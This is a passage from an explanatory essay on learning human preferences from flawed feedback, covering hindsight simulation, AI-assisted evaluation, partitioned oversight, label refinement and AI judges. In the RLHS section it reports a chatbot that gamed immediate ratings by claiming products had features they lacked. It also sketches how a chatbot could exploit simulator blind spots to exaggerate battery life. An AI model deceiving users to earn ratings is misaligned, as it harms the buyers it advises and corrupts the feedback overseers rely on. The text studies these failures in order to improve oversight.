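A sensible explanation probably takes more information to describe than an absurd one. It would have to specify, for example, how strongly irrelevant numbers influence what a person will pay. In one experiment that Armstrong and Mindermann cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected their offers for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. It also has to specify which actions count as mistakes, and people from different cultures, or the same person on different days, judge this differently. If the sensible explanation takes 1,000 more bits to describe, a learner that halves the probability for each extra bit will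 practically never choose it.

This last step is a conjecture, since nobody has a formal definition of a sensible explanation. The result also depends on the programming language, because one could design a language in which the sensible explanation is very short. Another problem doesn't depend on the conjecture. If we reverse all the utilities in the sensible explanation, and reverse the planner so that it pursues the opposite of what it is given, the behaviour is the same and the description is only slightly longer. Signed trust has the same problem, since reversing every utility and every source's trust leaves its predictions unchanged.

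*Strong implication of preference uncertainty* points out that in physics, if two theories will always make the same predictions, we can use either one. With preferences, the choice between two such explanations matters, because a learner trying to help the patient will supply lens A under one and lens B under the other.

Armstrong and Mindermann do not conclude that inferring preferences is hopeless, because people do it all the time and often agree with one another. People must therefore share assumptions they did not learn from behaviour alone. Armstrong and Mindermann call these "normative assumptions", and most replies to their argument amount to choosing some.

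The usual assumption is that people choose the better option most of the time, with random errors. The Bradley–Terry model assumes this when β is positive, which rules out the reversed explanation. But the assumption is too strong because it treats a systematic mistake as a preference. Owain Evans and colleagues instead modelled particular biases, such as giving too much weight to immediate rewards, and estimated their strength along with the person's preferences. This works if the list of biases includes the ones that matter. A more flexible approach starts with a model of a planner that makes only random errors, then adjusts it to fit the person's behaviour. It assumes the true planner is not too far from the starting point.

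A learner can also study the planner in cases where it already knows what the person wants, and assume that the person makes the same kinds of mistakes elsewhere. Questions with known answers provide such cases. If annotators who want to be right keep choosing polished falsehoods, the learner has evidence that they are making a mistake rather than that they prefer falsehoods. Wen and colleagues paid evaluators more for correct judgements, which makes it more reasonable to assume that the evaluators were trying to be right. But the learner still has to assume that people who are fooled by polished answers about a story are also fooled by polished medical advice.

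In practice, the learner can often find out what people believed by asking them. If the robot's evaluators say they thought the hand was holding the ball, few people would doubt them. Formally, though, their statement is one more piece of behaviour, and it counts as evidence only if the learner assumes that people usually report their beliefs honestly and accurately. That assumption is safer for "I thought it had the ball" than for a person's account of why they preferred one chatbot reply to another, since most of Wu's participants defended choices they had not made.

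## Giving users better evidence, or measuring the outcome directly

A learner can correct for the evaluators' mistake about the robot hand if it is given what they believed, but a second camera would have prevented the mistake. Developers can often improve the evidence similarly, by letting users judge later, giving them help, or measuring the outcome with an instrument.

### Judging after the consequences

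A shopper who asks a chatbot which television to buy can rate the conversation immediately, but finds out only at home whether the screen has the 8K resolution they wanted. The rating therefore depends on a prediction, which the chatbot can influence. *RLHS* proposes hindsight simulation. Before rating the conversation, the evaluator sees a simulation of what the shopper would buy and how the purchase would turn out.

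In the main test, the chatbot could see the features and prices of three products, and the shopper could not. A larger language model played the shopper and simulated the outcomes. Buying nothing scored 0, and buying a product without the required feature scored −1. Buying a suitable product scored the lowest suitable price divided by the price paid, so a $1,500 television scored 0.67 if the cheapest suitable one cost $1,000.

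Training on immediate ratings produced a chatbot with an average rating of 0.97, on a scale from −1 to 1, and a true utility of −0.71. It had learned to claim that products had features they lacked. Training on hindsight ratings gave a lower average rating (0.41) but a higher true utility (0.18).

The researchers then asked 200 people to shop with one of two chatbots, after telling them which feature they needed.

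| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Rating right after the conversation (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after seeing the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The immediate ratings were almost identical, so a company that compared the chatbots on those ratings would have had no reason to prefer the honest one.

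In hindsight, buyers knew whether the product had the feature they needed, but not whether a cheaper one would have been enough. People who bought nothing got no new information. A chatbot could therefore steer shoppers to the most expensive suitable television and still get good hindsight ratings.

The simulation also has to run for long enough. If utility varies between 0 and 1 each day and each day counts 1% less than the one before, the most that a simulation of N days can miss is

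0.99^(N+1)/(1 − 0.99)

Of the total of 100 at stake, a one-month simulation can miss up to 73 and a one-year simulation up to 2.5. A simulated afternoon would be little help to someone choosing glasses that cause headaches after several weeks.

### When the simulation is wrong

*RLHS* argues that mistakes in the simulation are less dangerous than mistakes in the user's own predictions, because what the chatbot tells the user doesn't affect the simulation. When the researchers replaced the large simulator with the chatbot's own, much smaller model, true utility fell only from 0.18 to 0.12.

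Occasional simulator errors do little harm. Suppose the simulator shows a bad purchase as a success with probability m, and the evaluator rates an apparent success 1 and an apparent failure −1. The bad purchase then gets an average rating of 2m − 1. Honest advice to buy nothing is rated 0, so misleading the shopper gets a higher average rating only if m is above 50%.

Errors that always affect the same kind of outcome are worse. If the simulator never shows a battery wearing out, m is 100% for batteries, even if it is close to zero for everything else. Training would then teach the chatbot to be honest about screen resolution and to exaggerate battery life. The chatbot could benefit from this gap without influencing the simulator.

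The shopping task was also easy to simulate because a table of features lists whether a television has 8K resolution. No similar table exists for how a patient will feel six months after following a chatbot's advice about medication.

### Help that informs and help that persuades

An AI assistant can point out errors that an evaluator would miss, for example by writing a critique of the answer. Two AI systems can also debate, each arguing for a different answer while a person judges. Such help can make evaluators more accurate without making them better at spotting mistakes on their own.

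Suppose an AI system answers yes-or-no questions and is right 75% of the time. Without help, evaluators accept 70% of its right answers and 50% of its wrong ones, so their judgments are correct 65% of the time. With a persuasive assistant, they accept 90% of the right answers and 75% of the wrong ones, and their judgments are correct 74% of the time. But the gap between the two acceptance rates shrinks from 20 percentage points to 15, so their approval is weaker evidence that an answer is right.

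These evaluators would do better still by accepting everything, which is correct 75% of the time. To beat that, they must be more than three times as likely to reject a wrong answer as a right one. If the AI system were right 95% of the time, they would have to be more than 19 times as likely.

*Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments in which people found this difficult. In the first, 192 people answered questions about law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language, with help from a language model whose direct answers were right 75% of the time. Their accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, still below the model's. Half of them first read the model's arguments for both possible answers. This did not significantly improve their overall accuracy, but they were more accurate when the model's own answer was wrong. They also deferred to the model less. Talking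 to it roughly tripled the odds that they gave its answer, compared with a fivefold increase for those who had not read both arguments.

The second experiment gave people much more time. For each of 48 questions, 106 freelancers read the model's answer and then researched it online for about 20 minutes. Half also received a list of questions to look into, written by the model. The list did not improve accuracy, which was 73% with it and 74% without. Research made people more confident in the model's answers, including the wrong ones. This happened even in the group that earned $15 for each correct judgement.

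One of the Lojban questions suggests how this can happen. Its two translations of "At the funeral, I could do nothing but cry" differed only in the word for "cry". Someone who looked up the words for "at the funeral" would find that the model had translated them correctly. That might make the model seem reliable, but it would not be evidence for one translation over the other.

A separate group of ten people did the same research without seeing the model's answer and were right 73% of the time. Two of them scored higher than any of the 106 freelancers who had seen the answer, while another two scored 50% and 58%. Ten people are too few to show that working without it is better.

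The evidence on debate is mixed too. Recchia and colleagues review experiments in which debate beat advice from a single AI system, but the adviser in those experiments had to argue for the wrong answer half the time. When the adviser could argue for the answer it favoured, debate gave weaker AI judges no consistent advantage overall. Debate helped these judges when the adviser's answer was wrong and hurt them when it was right.

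Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, took the questions on which a small OpenAI model was least confident and showed people the model's two most likely answers, with a short explanation of each. People's accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, slightly above the model's 37.7%. It rose by 17.4 points on questions the model got right and by 5.3 points, which was not statistically significant, on questions it got wrong.

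They also tried splitting questions into smaller ones and asking people only about the parts where the model was unsure. This raised accuracy by 25 points on questions about long stories but did not help with spotting deception. The smaller questions covered what a conversation was about, while the deception was in what the AI system was trying to do.

AI assistance can make people's judgments more accurate when they have something definite to check. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), people checked court documents against a list of legal requirements, and an AI system gave a recommendation on each requirement. They caught most of its mistakes, and gained more accuracy by adopting its correct recommendations than they lost by adopting wrong ones.

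Shared help can also make people agree for the wrong reason. In a very small test in *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026), four reviewers who read the same AI critique of a scientific paper rated the paper 5, 5, 5 and 6. The original reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. The critique may have helped the reviewers who read it see the paper's true quality, or anchored them to one opinion. Either way, a method that estimates reliability from agreement, such as Dawid and Skene's, would rate those four as more reliable than the original reviewers.

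### Experts who can only rule answers out

*Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) uses annotators' ability to rule out wrong answers to measure an AI system's accuracy on questions that no single expert can answer. For example, an annotator who knows that Jacob Zuma has left office can reject him as South Africa's president without knowing who succeeded him.

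Suppose a patient has one of four possible diseases, each from a different medical field. The developer picks one of the four specialists at random and asks whether the patient has the disease from their field. A "no" rules out one option. If there are K options and the AI system avoids the ruled-out one in a share q of cases, then

accuracy = (K − 1)q − (K − 2)

The correct option is never ruled out, and the random choice of specialist makes each of the three wrong options equally likely to be ruled out. A wrong answer is therefore the ruled-out option one time in three, so if the AI system picks the ruled-out disease in 10% of cases, it must be wrong in 30%. The formula gives the same result, an accuracy of 3 × 0.9 − 2 = 0.7.

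Ruling out one option provides less information than giving the right answer, so the developer needs more labels. For the same precision, the number rises by a factor of

1 + (K − 2)/accuracy

That is about 3.9 in this example. With 16 options and an accuracy of 20%, it is 71.

The method estimated a language model's accuracy on a set of American medical exam questions at 90.6%, compared with 92.7% using the full answer key. It did much worse on a small set of Japanese financial reports that the model had to sort into 16 industries, where the estimate was 11% with a standard deviation of about 16 points. Yin and colleagues also used the estimates to choose between designs for AI agents, and the chosen designs beat hand-made ones on three benchmarks.

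The researchers generated the "no" answers in these tests from the answer key instead of asking specialists, so every one was correct. Real specialists make mistakes, and the formula magnifies them. Suppose each of the four specialists misses their own field's disease 10% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated to the AI system's. An AI system that is right 70% of the time would then appear to be right only 64% of the time.

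The method also needs a fixed list of options with one right answer, such as a list of possible diagnoses, where a cardiologist can rule out heart disease. It doesn't suit a patient's choice between drugs, because no specialist can rule out that the patient prefers a milder drug with fewer side effects.

### What an instrument measures, and what it misses

Instruments can measure some outcomes that users can't judge. For example, metabolic rate can show energy savings that most exoskeleton wearers can't feel. But researchers calculate metabolic rate from the wearer's breathing, which takes a few minutes to reflect a change in effort, so each measurement is slow.

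Metabolic rate also leaves out much of what wearers care about. A system that minimised it alone would ignore a strap that rubs or a push whose timing makes the walker feel unsteady.

Measurement and feedback work better together. Suppose a wearer is indifferent between a loose strap and a tight one that saves 30% of their energy, which they can easily feel. The learner can infer that, for this wearer, a 30% saving just makes up for the discomfort. It should then reject a tight strap that saves only 10%, but accept a setting that saves 10% and changes nothing else, even though the wearer can't feel the saving. This assumes that the value of a saving rises steadily with its size, and that there are no other differences between the settings that the instrument failed to measure.

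Audiologists can measure a hearing aid's output directly. In real-ear measurement, they place a thin tube connected to a microphone in the patient's ear canal, play recorded speech and compare the amplification with a target calculated from the patient's hearing test. Many audiologists instead use the manufacturer's default setting, which often amplifies high frequencies too little. *Differences in Word and Phoneme Recognition in Quiet, Sentence Recognition in Noise* (2020) cites a study of five manufacturers' hearing aids in which most defaults fell 7 to 10 dB below the target at high frequencies. The typical preference threshold at these frequencies was about 9 dB for short sentences, so many patients would not notice the error in a clinic.

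The 2020 study compared the two approaches in 24 first-time users, who wore their hearing aids for four weeks with each setting. With the measured setting, they recognised 15 percentage points more words in soft speech and 4 points more in speech at an average level. They understood sentences in noise equally well with both. Neither the participants nor the person testing them knew which setting was which, and 79% preferred the measured one. A majority that large would occur by chance about once in 300 times. These users could recognise a better setting after using both for weeks, even if a short comparison would not have revealed it.

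Still, about one in five preferred the default. Real-ear measurement, which uses a microphone in the ear canal, shows whether a hearing aid meets its target, but not whether the target suits the wearer. It could not distinguish the listeners who liked extra bass from those who disliked it.

### Paying for better evidence

Measurements and expert judgements cost more than quick ratings, so a developer with a fixed budget has to choose between a few good labels and many poor ones. *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation* (Mallen and Belrose, 2024) compares these options for training a language model to classify text, assuming that a good label costs $1 and a poor one, from a small AI model, costs 10 cents.

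Buying only poor labels worked best on a budget of $64 or less, and buying only good ones worked best at $1,024 or more. With $256 to $512, the language model did best when it trained first on many poor labels and then on fewer good ones. The exact amounts depend on the task and the model, and larger models needed fewer good labels. Poor labels help here only because they are right more often than wrong.

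### Using comparisons to repair training examples

Developers can also change what they do with unreliable comparisons. They usually train a language model in two stages. It first learns to imitate example answers, and then learns from comparisons, through RLHF or DPO. Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt (2025), in *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More than Preference Optimization under Weak Supervision*, propose using the comparisons to improve the examples instead. Each round of their method has five steps:

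1. Split the examples into two halves.
2. Train one model on each half.
3. Have each model write new answers to the questions in the other half, so that it can't repeat answers it has memorised.
4. Ask the annotator to compare each new answer with the existing one.
5. Replace the existing answer where the annotator prefers the new one, up to a limit of 15% of the examples per round.

The developer then trains a new model on the revised examples, because a model that had already learned the old mistakes might keep them.

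Suppose 40% of the existing answers and 40% of the new ones are right, independently of each other. Exactly one answer is then right in 48% of pairs. If annotators pick the right one in 60% of those pairs and there is no limit on replacements, the share of right answers in the data rises to 44.8%. If a polished style misleads them and they pick the right one only 40% of the time, the share falls to 35.2%. So the method doesn't correct a systematic error, but each comparison can only choose between two answers that have already been written, whereas DPO can keep pushing the model towards whatever annotators seem to like.

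Ye and colleagues tested the method on mathematics, database queries and following instructions safely, using small language models to supply both the flawed examples and the unreliable comparisons. In all four settings, repairing the examples improved the trained model more than DPO did. DPO worked well when the comparisons were accurate, but with unreliable ones it brought little or no improvement and sometimes made the model worse. When the penalty for moving away from its starting point was weak, the model learned the annotators' mistakes, and when the penalty was strong, it couldn't move far enough to unlearn the mistakes in the original examples.

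They also gave people only one to two minutes to write each example and up to a minute for each comparison. One person, asked to explain a "random forest", a machine-learning method, described a forest that is missing from maps. Another worker replaced this with a model's correct explanation. Over two rounds, repairing the examples again beat DPO, though DPO brought some improvement. The results suggest that these workers could compare answers fairly reliably, so the experiment is weaker evidence about people who are badly misled.

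The comparisons were necessary even though they were unreliable. Replacing examples with new answers, without asking anyone to compare them, lowered performance. The study tested only DPO, so RLHF with a separate reward model might do better.

### Replacing users with AI judges

If users judge poorly, a developer might use another AI model as the judge instead. AI judges are cheap, don't get tired, and often have more knowledge than the user. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026) tested whether AI judges can recognise the improvements that users' feedback makes possible.

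The researchers planted errors in good answers, for example by swapping a cause with its effect or deleting the condition from a command that erases database records. They also collected 1,000 real conversations in which users complained about an answer. A language model then revised each answer twice, once with the feedback and once without it, and a stronger model judged which revision was better. The last column of the table covers only the cases where the revision with feedback fixed the problem and the revision without it did not.

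| Error and revising model | Fixed without feedback | Fixed with feedback | Judge preferred the fixed answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted error, larger model | 86% | 96% | 55% |
| Planted error, smaller model | 43% | 78% | 81% |
| Real complaint, larger model | 70% | 89% | 34% |
| Real complaint, smaller model | 26% | 53% | 54% |

Feedback helped in every row, but the judge often failed to prefer the improved answer. Ties counted as failures, so 34% doesn't mean that the judge preferred the unfixed answer in the other 66% of cases.

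The judge could detect the planted errors in simpler comparisons, preferring the original answer at least 96% of the time over a copy that differed only in the error. Revisions made without feedback contained more stylistic changes, and Don-Yehiya and colleagues conclude that these changes drew the judge's preference away from the correction.

The results for real complaints provide weaker evidence than those for planted errors. An AI model also decided which revisions had fixed the problem, and its decisions on real complaints agreed only weakly with a human annotator's. Agreement was 0.24, compared with 0.81 for planted errors, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Some users may also have been wrong to complain, in which case the judge was right to prefer the answer that ignored them.

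The judge did better on the smaller model's planted errors because it was much more capable than that model. In another test, where the larger revising model was the judge, it chose correctly on 88% of the questions where it could correct its own answer without feedback, but on 72% of those where it had needed feedback. An AI judge is therefore least reliable where a user's complaint would add the most. A better judge would catch more mistakes, but a developer training its most capable model has no stronger model to use as the judge.

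An AI judge can still be useful if it has the user's feedback. "Does this revision fix what the user complained about?" is a narrower question than "Which answer is better?" On planted errors, the AI's answers to the narrower question agreed well with a person's. In a smaller test, even feedback indicating only that something was wrong raised the smaller model's success rate from 49% to 60%.

The experiment probably understates what users contribute, because the researchers removed complaints that reflected one person's wishes. Their filter kept only 48% of the real feedback. It was meant to exclude, for example, feedback from a user who asks for a pasta recipe and later says that it should be vegan. The first recipe may have been excellent, and a judge that saw only the original request would have had no reason to mark it down.
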